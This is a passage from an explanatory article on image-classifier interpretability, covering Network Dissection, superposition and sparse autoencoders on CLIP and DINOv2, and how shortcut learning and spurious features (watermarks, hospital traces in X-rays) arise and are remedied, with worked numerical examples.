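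The list of concepts probably accounts for part of the difference. According to *Learned Features*, 91 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG trained on ImageNet matched "dog", and another 193 matched nothing on the list. The network has to distinguish 120 dog breeds, so some of the 91 units may respond to differences between dogs that Broden has no labels for, but all 91 count as one concept. This comparison would therefore understate the variety of features detected by a network with highly specialised dog detectors.

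AlexNet had the lowest count, followed by GoogLeNet, VGG, DenseNet and then ResNet, which had the highest. Deeper networks generally had higher counts, but VGG had the highest count per unit in the layer. A higher count didn't always go with higher accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of concepts in AlexNet while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%.

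The study also included twelve networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled picture or putting video frames in order. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One, trained to add colour to grey pictures, had almost no colour units, as one would expect given that its input had no colour. Another, trained to predict the sound that accompanies a video, had some detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars make characteristic sounds. A network trained to write captions formed many object detectors. These results date from 2017, and methods for training without labels have changed a great deal since.

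Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in its data set. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also raises the reverse problem, that only about a quarter of the concepts in the data set match any unit. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate written descriptions of units, notes that Network Dissection also gives each unit a single concept, which is a problem if the unit responds to several.

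### Units with more than one meaning

In GoogLeNet trained on Places365, one unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. The extended study treats both as generalisations. Horses and dogs share a body plan, and the body of a jet is roughly a white ellipsoid. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to features with no such connection, for example fur in one photograph and car doors in another. It isn't always obvious whether a connection exists, as with the jets and ellipsoids.

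The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

A layer with two units and three features is enough to show how this works. Let the features have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

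A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a feature, which estimates how strongly it is present, is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the feature's direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers all three strengths from two activations without error. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half their true strength.

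Superposition therefore works well if features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of things in photographs. But it makes both units in this example hard to interpret, because the first changes with all three features and the second rises with B and falls with C. A layer with hundreds of units can hold very many directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the errors can be much smaller than they are here.

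The rotation experiment showed that units are more interpretable than random directions. This is compatible with superposition, which implies that some well-chosen directions are more interpretable than units. Superposition remains a hypothesis for real classifiers because nobody has a list of their true features to compare with.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such directions. Researchers train it on activations x that they have recorded from one layer of a finished network. In the standard version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out, it computes

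z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, z. The second line rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, the columns of W₂, each multiplied by one of the numbers in z. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction with its number in z is an entry. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding loss, applied to activations instead of pixels. Its second term again penalizes using many entries.

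The two-unit layer shows why the penalty can lead to the right directions. A dictionary with the entries A, B and C rebuilds feature B from one entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose entries point left, right, up and down rebuilds it from 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for the higher penalty of 1.37λ.

Now suppose that A and B nearly always occur together. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1, so a single entry in that direction adds a penalty of λ, whereas separate entries for A and B add 2λ. Training therefore favors learning the pair as one entry. Which features the autoencoder combines depends on what occurs together in the training pictures, and people may have no word for the combination.

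*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among several known failures. The opposite failure is splitting, where one concept is spread over several entries. In absorption, a general entry misses some of the cases it should respond to. For example, an entry for animals might stop responding to dogs because another entry covers them.

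The penalty also makes the entries too weak. If one entry of strength z rebuilds a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries to zero.

InceptionV1's curve detectors were a rare test case for sparse autoencoders because researchers already knew roughly what was missing from the known set. Gorton used the method to find more curve detectors that help fill the gaps in orientation between the original ten, so the network had already encoded those orientations.

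### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Recent work mostly applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, especially CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary vision transformer. To compare the autoencoders' entries with units, the researchers prepared displays of what activated each one most. They rated 640 displays per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which displays showed entries and which showed units. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated displays. Both groups gave entries higher ratings than units in every layer. However, as with all top-activating pictures, a display can be easy to name and still mislead about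 what the entry or unit responds to.

The researchers also named about 6,600 entries by hand. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, while object parts and whole objects were more common later, as in convolutional networks. The ordinary transformer's second layer had curve detectors that together covered all orientations. One early entry detected L-shaped corners but failed to respond when the same corner was split across patches, a peculiarity of networks that cut pictures into squares.

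A second experiment tested how much the entries affect the model's output. For each of 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the researchers kept the entries with the largest estimated effect on the class's logit and set all the others to their median values. They then measured how much of the logit, relative to the average over all classes, remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes, 94% remained for the ordinary transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. When they selected units instead, 61%, 43% and 32% remained. This is better evidence for dictionaries than the ratings are, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the entries.

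Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a related kind of dictionary to rebuild part of each CLIP layer's output from entries in that layer and earlier ones. The dictionaries typically accounted for 89% to 95% of the variation. Substituting the rebuilt output for the original in later layers didn't reduce accuracy much, and sometimes raised it. In one CLIP model they examined layer by layer, the middle layers were the hardest to rebuild. Raters in the 2025 study had also found entries from middle layers harder to interpret than those from early or late layers.

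Olson and colleagues looked for entries that match whole categories in WordNet, the hierarchy of English concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each entry, they found the smallest category containing every class it responds to, then calculated what share of that category's classes it covers. An entry that responds to every whale class and nothing else scores 1. In DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 entries scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the network's own units. Training clearly makes a difference, but only about one in a thousand entries scored this high, and an entry that responds to a single class automatically scores 1. In the layer the researchers describe most closely, 90 entries fully covered a category of several classes, such as warships or woodwind instruments.

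They also trained linear classifiers on the entries instead of the original activations. For DINOv2, accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet, from 83.2% to 83.8%, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. The autoencoders had trained only on ImageNet's photographs, so they may have discarded information that matters mainly for other kinds of pictures.

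### Checking entries against annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 against concepts that people had annotated in two image collections: CUB, which describes birds by 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO, which labels the objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they looked for a group of one to three dictionary entries that was active on the pictures that show it. They scored each match with F₁, which is 1 if the entries are active on exactly the pictures with the concept and falls with each miss or false alarm.

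Groups matched better than single entries. This is consistent with splitting, but the simplest form of the search was bound to produce it, because it adds an entry to a group only if the score improves. The comparison with linear probes is more informative. For CLIP's bird attributes, probes trained on the same activations did much better than the entries, so the activations hold information about these attributes that the dictionaries did not isolate.

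An entry can also match a concept for the wrong reason. For instance, an entry that responds to water would match many pictures of ducks. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. If the entries matched to "spotted breast" really respond to spots, they should switch on after the edit, and entries matched to the removed attribute should switch off.

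Entries from trained dictionaries tended to respond in the right direction, while an untrained dictionary and random activations scored close to zero. The researchers tried dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 entries. For TopK dictionaries on birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Even an untrained dictionary matches the annotations better as it grows, because more entries mean more accidental matches.

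The same controls exposed problems with scores that other researchers use. The monosemanticity score, which is meant to measure whether an entry responds to similar pictures, changed little when the researchers replaced a trained dictionary with an untrained one or with random activations. Another score, which measures how well the dictionary preserves the relations between neighbouring pictures, was higher for the untrained dictionary. A good value on either score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

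### Automatic names and repeated training

Network Dissection needs a list of labelled concepts. Language models can propose names without one, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from text research for testing these names. They divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and have a captioning model describe every cell. A language model receives the captions from five pictures that strongly activate an entry, along with each cell's activation, and proposes a name. It then receives captions from ten more pictures, five that strongly activate the entry and five chosen at random, and uses the name to predict the activations. The name's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

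Chiaburu and colleagues combined three kinds of autoencoder with three vision transformers and three picture collections. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one combination, as a control, gave a score of −0.01. A dictionary could reconstruct the activations accurately and still yield poor names. The one with the lowest score accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Most of the common measures of dictionary quality did not agree with this score or with one another.

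In a small survey, people tried the same task for two entries, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. Their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 pictures, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or very strong.

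The low scores may be partly due to the captions, which can leave out the detail that activates an entry. The simplest kind of autoencoder tested was not very sparse, with about half of its entries active at a time. The kind with fewer than 1% active scored best overall, at 0.28 to 0.43. The comparison covers only dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the networks' own units would have been any easier to name.

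An autoencoder starts from random weights, so two training runs may rebuild the activations about equally well with different entries. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five studies from 2025 and 2026 that describe the entries as unstable or fragile. This is plausible because, when merging two features gives about the same loss as keeping them apart, the starting weights can determine which happens. A list of entries from a single run may therefore reflect that run as much as the classifier. An entry that reappears in several runs is better evidence of something in the classifier.

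### Where an entry is active and what activates it

In a vision transformer, the patches where an entry is most active may not contain what activates it, because each token takes in information from other patches at every layer. Researchers who name an entry from its top patches can therefore misname it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP entry they named "despair". In their example, it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but it responded only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face.

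To find the cause of an activation, researchers traced it back to the input patches with several attribution methods. They tested the result by inserting patches from the original image into a blank one, in order of estimated importance. The activation recovered faster with the traced patches than with the patches where it had been strongest.

The researchers also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by eye. Entries whose active patches were away from the part of the image that activated them were rare before the ninth layer and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Unlike the insertion test, this figure depends on the researchers' judgement of a small sample. For most entries, the top patches were in the right part of the picture.

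In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the same assumption without attribution methods. They cut two overlapping crops from a picture, the second shifted one patch across and one down. The shared area has identical pixels in both crops, so an entry that depends only on local content should be active on the same parts of it. Most entries in CLIP's last layer passed this test, but the active patches moved substantially for 15% of the entries in one version of CLIP, and for 29% and 32% in two others. In the paper's examples, the top pictures for these unstable entries also tended to have less in common.

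They then subtracted either the stable or the unstable entries from the patch activations and trained new linear probes to predict the ImageNet class. Removing the unstable entries raised accuracy slightly in all three versions of CLIP. Removing the stable ones lowered it from 74.8% to 64.9% in the smallest version and from 80.8% to 78.3% in a larger one, but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% in the version that takes higher-resolution pictures. Because they trained a new probe each time, these figures measure how well a probe can predict the class from the remaining activations, not which entries CLIP itself relies on.

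## How training data decides which features a classifier uses

A classifier can correctly label a photograph of a cow in a meadow using any of several features, including the horns, the hide and the grass. If each of these features predicts the label in the training photographs, many different sets of weights fit those photographs about equally well, and the labels alone don't determine which set training produces.

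Which features a classifier uses depends partly on how often each one indicates the right label and how easily training can pick it up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these the feature's predictivity and availability. A large, high-contrast or simple feature has an advantage that its predictivity doesn't explain. It also matters how often the features disagree, because only pictures in which grass and horns indicate different classes provide evidence about which is the better guide.

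### A worked example with two features

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and two inputs. The object, x₁, equals y in every image, so it is always right. The background, x₂, equals 3y in 95% of the images and −3y in the other 5%. Its amplitude is 3 because backgrounds tend to fill more of the picture. The logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the classifier answers +1 if the logit is positive. For two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

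loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The margin m is positive when the answer is right. A training step of size h adds the average of h · s · y · x to the weights, where s = 1 / (1 + e^m) is the size of the error signal. If both weights start at zero, s is 0.5 for every image. The average of y·x₁ is 1, and the average of y·x₂ is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, so the first step gives

w = h(0.5, 1.35)

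After one training step, the background's weight is 2.7 times the object's. The background's values are also three times as large, so it contributes 3 × 1.35h = 4.05h to the logit, against 0.5h from the object, or 8.1 times as much. Its larger amplitude increases both the weight set in training and the product when the classifier applies that weight. When the two features disagree, the classifier's output therefore always follows the background, although it is the less reliable feature.

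If the training set has no conflicting images, every image is y(1, 3), so every step adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the weights, and they stay in that ratio however long training lasts. The classifier then gets a new image of class +1 with a misleading background, (1, −3), wrong, because it adds 1 for the object and subtracts 9 for the background. Its accuracy is still perfect on the training images and on any test images collected in the same way.

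Now put the 5% back. The classifier gets these images right only if w₁ is greater than 3w₂. As training continues and the margins grow, s is close to e^(−m), and the two groups of images pull equally hard on the background's weight when

0.95 e^(−(w₁ + 3w₂)) = 0.05 e^(−(w₁ − 3w₂))

which gives w₂ = (ln 19) / 6, or about 0.49. The background's weight settles there while the object's keeps growing, so the ratio of the weights tends to (1, 0). But the object's weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With h = 0.1, the classifier needs more than 200 steps to get the conflicting images right, several thousand to make the object's weight ten times the background's, and about 400,000 to make it twenty times.

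### Why an early lead lasts

The object's weight rises slowly because the error signal, s, shrinks for most of the images. After about 40 steps, s has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05 for images with a matching background, because the background alone is nearly enough to classify them. These images also contain the object, but with such a small error signal they barely change any weight, including the object's. For the conflicting images, s is nearly 0.9, so they account for about half of the continuing increase in the object's weight despite making up only a twentieth of the collection. Without conflicting images in the training set, the object's weight would rise even more slowly.

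*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it in a small ReLU network that learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement of the points, no straight line separated the classes, and the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, and the network ignored the vertical one. Training for longer or changing the regulariser, optimiser or architecture did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

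Networks tend to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones, so which feature a network learns first often depends on complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this tendency, called simplicity bias, using data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomised some of them and measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC was still 1.00 when they randomised all the complex features, but it fell to about 0.5, which is chance, when they randomised only the simplest one.

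These data sets were wholly or partly artificial. One, for example, joined handwritten digits to small photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such data to the lack of a rigorous definition of a feature, which makes the claim hard to test on ordinary photographs. Hardly any feature in photographs predicts the label perfectly, so some error signal should remain from which the network can learn other features.

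### Trading predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how strongly it appears in the input. They generated data from a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, then multiplied the shortcut by a larger number than the core feature before mixing both into the input. They tested each trained network on a grid of combinations of the two features and scored how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They call this score reliance, but it is closer to cue preference because many of the combinations put the features in conflict. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus that of a statistically optimal classifier.

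When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth. It was small in linear networks and much larger in networks with a ReLU or similar nonlinear activation.

That last result is compatible with the worked example, in which a linear classifier followed the background, because the data differ. Both of Hermann and colleagues' features were sometimes wrong, so no weights could classify every image correctly, and the loss had a minimum at moderate weights. A linear classifier can offset a threefold amplification by dividing the weight by three, so its predictions at the minimum don't depend on amplitude. In the worked example, amplitude matters because training hasn't run for long enough, or because the features never conflict in the images, so the data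 don't determine which one to use.

Amplifying a feature can bias a ReLU network toward it. Hermann and colleagues used several approximations to derive when this happens in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network should be more sensitive to the more amplified of two features if that feature's amplitude, multiplied by the distance between the classes along it, exceeds the same product for the other feature. If a core feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 85% of the time, the shortcut needs an amplification of only about 1.24 relative to the core feature to reach the tipping point. The formula predicts which feature the network favors but not by how much.

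The same team then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, with the two colours as the features. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. In a second experiment, it learned to classify birds on land or water backgrounds, with the bird itself indicating the label in 99% of the training pictures. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on those pictures, so a background's availability depends partly on size and colour.

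### Background swaps on ImageNet

Xiao and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto other backgrounds and showed that the same thing happens with ordinary training photographs. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. Backgrounds are therefore quite predictive of ImageNet's labels, at least for broad classes such as "bird" or "vehicle".

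They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background did this for about half of the non-insect objects. A worst-case search is weak evidence of how often such pairs occur in practice, though.

The estimate that a network needs the background to classify 35% of pictures correctly is probably too high. It is based on pictures that the network classified correctly when shown the full picture but incorrectly when the object was on a random background, which can itself suggest a wrong class. The plain black, white or noise backgrounds that Bersch and colleagues used as controls contain no such misleading scene.

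More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. The training set also made a large difference, which the researchers could only partly explain. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy when backgrounds were random instead of matching, while one trained only on the nine broad classes lost 14.3. In a separate test, finer labels, which could have made the network rely more on the object, reduced the loss by only 2.3 points. Adding more pictures of the same classes hardly reduced it at all.

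### Catalogues of spurious features

Backgrounds are an obvious shortcut to test for, but a class can also have shortcuts that nobody would think to test. Researchers have therefore searched for shortcuts systematically, usually calling them spurious features.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, since the units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five last-layer units that contributed most to the class's logit on average. Paid workers looked at the pictures that activated each unit most and judged whether it responded to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were spurious. The 232 classes were mostly ones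 on which networks do especially well or badly, so the proportion of spurious units may differ for the rest of ImageNet.

The researchers then added mild noise to the regions that these units respond to and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. It classified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes correctly. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects. Noise hides only some features of a region, so this is a weaker test of reliance than removing the region.

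In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful spurious features, which are enough on their own to make a network predict a class when its object is absent. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across a set of examples, to split the weighted sum behind each class's logit into components. They then altered a grey image to increase one component. A component was a candidate if the resulting image showed something other than the object and the network still confidently predicted the class. One researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and after a second person checked the candidates, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

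The best evidence comes from ordinary photographs, in which four networks classified bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They also classified photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class too. A feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one is visible in another 15%. A shortcut therefore doesn't have to appear in most of a class's pictures, as long as the pictures it does appear in have that class's label, as pictures with feeders do.

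They built a test from such photographs, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. A network's score is the probability that it rates a real picture of the class above a picture with only the spurious feature, averaged over the classes. Among networks trained only on the 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, scored 0.803 and a vision transformer scored 0.850. Versions first trained on ImageNet's 21,000-class collection scored 0.910 and 0.917. That collection has classes for some of the spurious objects, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it penalizes confusing them with hummingbirds and koalas. Several models trained on even larger collections, including versions of CLIP, did no better.

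The test used only pictures that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, so the scores don't measure how often such errors occur in everyday use. But they show that networks with different designs make the same errors, which suggests that the training pictures are the common cause.

### Watermarks and X-rays

Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. Hans was a horse who became famous around 1900 for apparently doing arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are cases of one problem, which may also occur in animal and human learning.

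The best-known case in image classification is a winning method from the PASCAL VOC competition, examined by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Many of the competition's horse pictures came from Flickr with a copyright tag, and the method used the tag to recognise horses (summarised in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The organisers and competitors overlooked this for years. The scores could not have exposed it, because the test pictures came from the same source. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later described the same behaviour in a network trained on these pictures, with the watermark highlighted in one example and the rider in another.

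When a medical image classifier learns a shortcut, the shortcut is often a trace of the hospital where the image was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the detector did poorly at other hospitals because it had learned to identify where an X-ray came from. Knowing the hospital helps a network predict pneumonia if the disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's.

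The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme example of this. To get enough examples quickly, researchers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from new collections with X-rays of other people from older ones, so an image's source almost determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the resulting systems relied on such confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They warn that good results on outside data aren't sufficient proof that a system detects disease. One reason is that an outside collection may contain the same shortcut.

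A casual viewer would not notice some of these cues. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) identified two of them, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings. Cropping can't remove either, because both affect the whole image.

### Models trained without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that models trained without labels can also learn shortcuts, even though there is no label for a shortcut to predict. Their study came out in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

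A simple COVID-19 classifier trained on the activations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, scored 88.6% overall. Among X-rays of people without COVID-19, it wrongly flagged none of the 45 from an older American collection but 10 of the 25 (40%) from the newer collection that had also supplied the positive cases. The true rate for the newer collection is uncertain because the sample is small, but the contrast with the older one is large. An explanation method suggested that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays as similar because of text printed on them.

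The researchers also compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by matching altered crops of the same picture, and with a network trained on labels. They trained classifiers on top of each model for ImageNet's eight truck classes and sixteen fish classes. Some of the garbage truck pictures have a text logo in the lower left corner, and some of the fish pictures include people. The researchers then tested the classifiers on pictures in which these cues no longer helped. They added a logo to every truck picture, and for the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

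| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy from the logos, and Barlow Twins lost the most on the fish pictures with people. The network trained on labels also lost 2 points on those pictures, so they may simply be harder to classify.

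Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come less from the data than from how these models learn. For instance, CLIP's objective rewards reading text in images because captions often repeat that text. The comparison supports this conclusion only in part, since CLIP was also trained on different images. An objective can also reward only cues that are present in the training images.

Their last case is a factory defect detector that measures how far a picture differs, pixel by pixel, from pictures of good products. It missed 4% of defects at first and 26% after a switch to smoother image resizing. The new method produced better pictures but removed fine detail that the detector had been using. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), had found similar behaviour in every detector it tested.

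### Features that the decision leaves out

A classifier that relies on the background to label a picture may still encode the object. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson introduced a way to test this, called last-layer retraining, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They keep all of a trained network except its last layer, and train a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicts the label.

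The worked example shows why retraining only the last layer can succeed quickly. Suppose that layer receives the two features x₁ and x₂, and half of the new images have misleading backgrounds. The average of y·x₂ is then 0, so the first step sets the weights to h(0.5, 0), and the background's weight stays at zero. The earlier layers must already supply x₁ because they don't change. As with a linear probe, any improvement on the images with misleading backgrounds must come from information those layers already encoded.

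Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical images. They agree that it can raise accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst, but found that the retrained classifier was still susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a last-layer unit can respond to both the object and the background, so changing the unit's weight can't keep one and drop the other.

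The method's success suggests that the network learned to detect the object despite the shortcut. A strict reading of gradient starvation would rule this out, but starvation is complete only if the shortcut fits every training image, and real shortcuts seldom do. Networks in these experiments were also often pretrained on a broad collection such as ImageNet, so they may have learned the object before they were trained on images with the shortcut.

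### Tracing a feature to its training pictures

Data attribution means finding out which training pictures are responsible for something that a network has learned. In the worked example, simple arithmetic is enough, because the weights after the first step are an average with one term per training image. Take the test image (1, −3), which belongs to class +1 but has a misleading background. A training image with a matching background changes its logit by

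h × 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) = −4h

and a training image with a conflicting background changes it by

h × 0.5 × (1 × 1 + (−3) × (−3)) = +5h

Multiplying each by its share of the collection and adding the results gives 0.95 × (−4h) + 0.05 × 5h = −3.55h, which equals the logit computed from the weights. The total is negative because matching images outnumber conflicting ones 19 to 1, even though each conflicting image raises the logit slightly more than each matching image lowers it.

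The same calculation works for a deep network if gradients replace the images. A training step on one picture changes every weight slightly, and the gradient of the test logit gives the approximate effect of those changes on the logit. Adding up these effects over all the steps estimates the picture's total influence. Because this takes a lot of computation, researchers often use influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. These use only the finished network to estimate how an output would change if a given training picture had been missing.

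To trace a feature instead of a single answer, one can average the influence over test pictures that contain only the feature, such as feeders without birds. The training pictures that most raise the "hummingbird" logit on these test pictures should be those with feeders. All these estimates are approximate, and the direct check is to remove the suspected pictures, retrain the network and see whether it still makes the mistake.

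It takes less work to sort a class's training pictures by how strongly they activate the feature, as Neuhaus and colleagues did to find the feeders. This finds the pictures that contain the feature, but it doesn't prove that they caused the network to learn it.

### What the remedies achieve

**Rebalancing** gives images with conflicting features more weight in training, or removes some of the others. In the worked example, counting each conflicting image 19 times has the same effect as having equal numbers of both kinds, and training never gives the background any weight. Finding the conflicting images is difficult, and Neuhaus and colleagues judged that doing this for all the affected ImageNet classes would take too much labelling. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also reports that simplicity bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut,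 if one group of images is more complex for the network than another.

**Group-aware training** sorts the pictures by label and shortcut, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. In the worked example, the conflicting images are the worst group as long as the background has any positive weight, so training keeps pushing that weight towards zero. Someone still has to label the groups, which methods such as the one in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) try to avoid. A common approach is to infer the groups from a first network's mistakes. This works perfectly in the worked example, where the mistakes early in training are exactly the conflicting images, but in a real collection the mistakes also include blurred and wrongly labelled pictures.

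**Added counterexamples** have the most clearly measured effect. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and its accuracy on such pictures was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the originals. When every object had a background from one particular wrong class, the advantage was 22.3 points. However, the network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the classifier will be used on objects in unusual settings, such as cows on beaches.

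Researchers can also **edit the finished network**. Neuhaus and colleagues subtract a spurious component's contribution from the class's logit whenever that contribution is positive. In the adversarially trained network where they had found the features, this raised the score on their test from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. In modern networks, it barely reduced accuracy but also improved the test score only slightly, from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L. Kauffmann and colleagues had more success with a single well-defined cue. Removing the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised accuracy on truck pictures with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0%.

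Most of these methods require someone to find the shortcut first. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers removed several known confounders, including large age differences between the groups, from a collection of COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays, and cropped the images to the lungs. The networks still learned to use differences between the data sources. The researchers could only guess what these differences were. They suggested that some patients may have been standing and others lying down, or that one machine may have served the COVID-19 ward.

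## Texture, shape and colour in the classifier's decision

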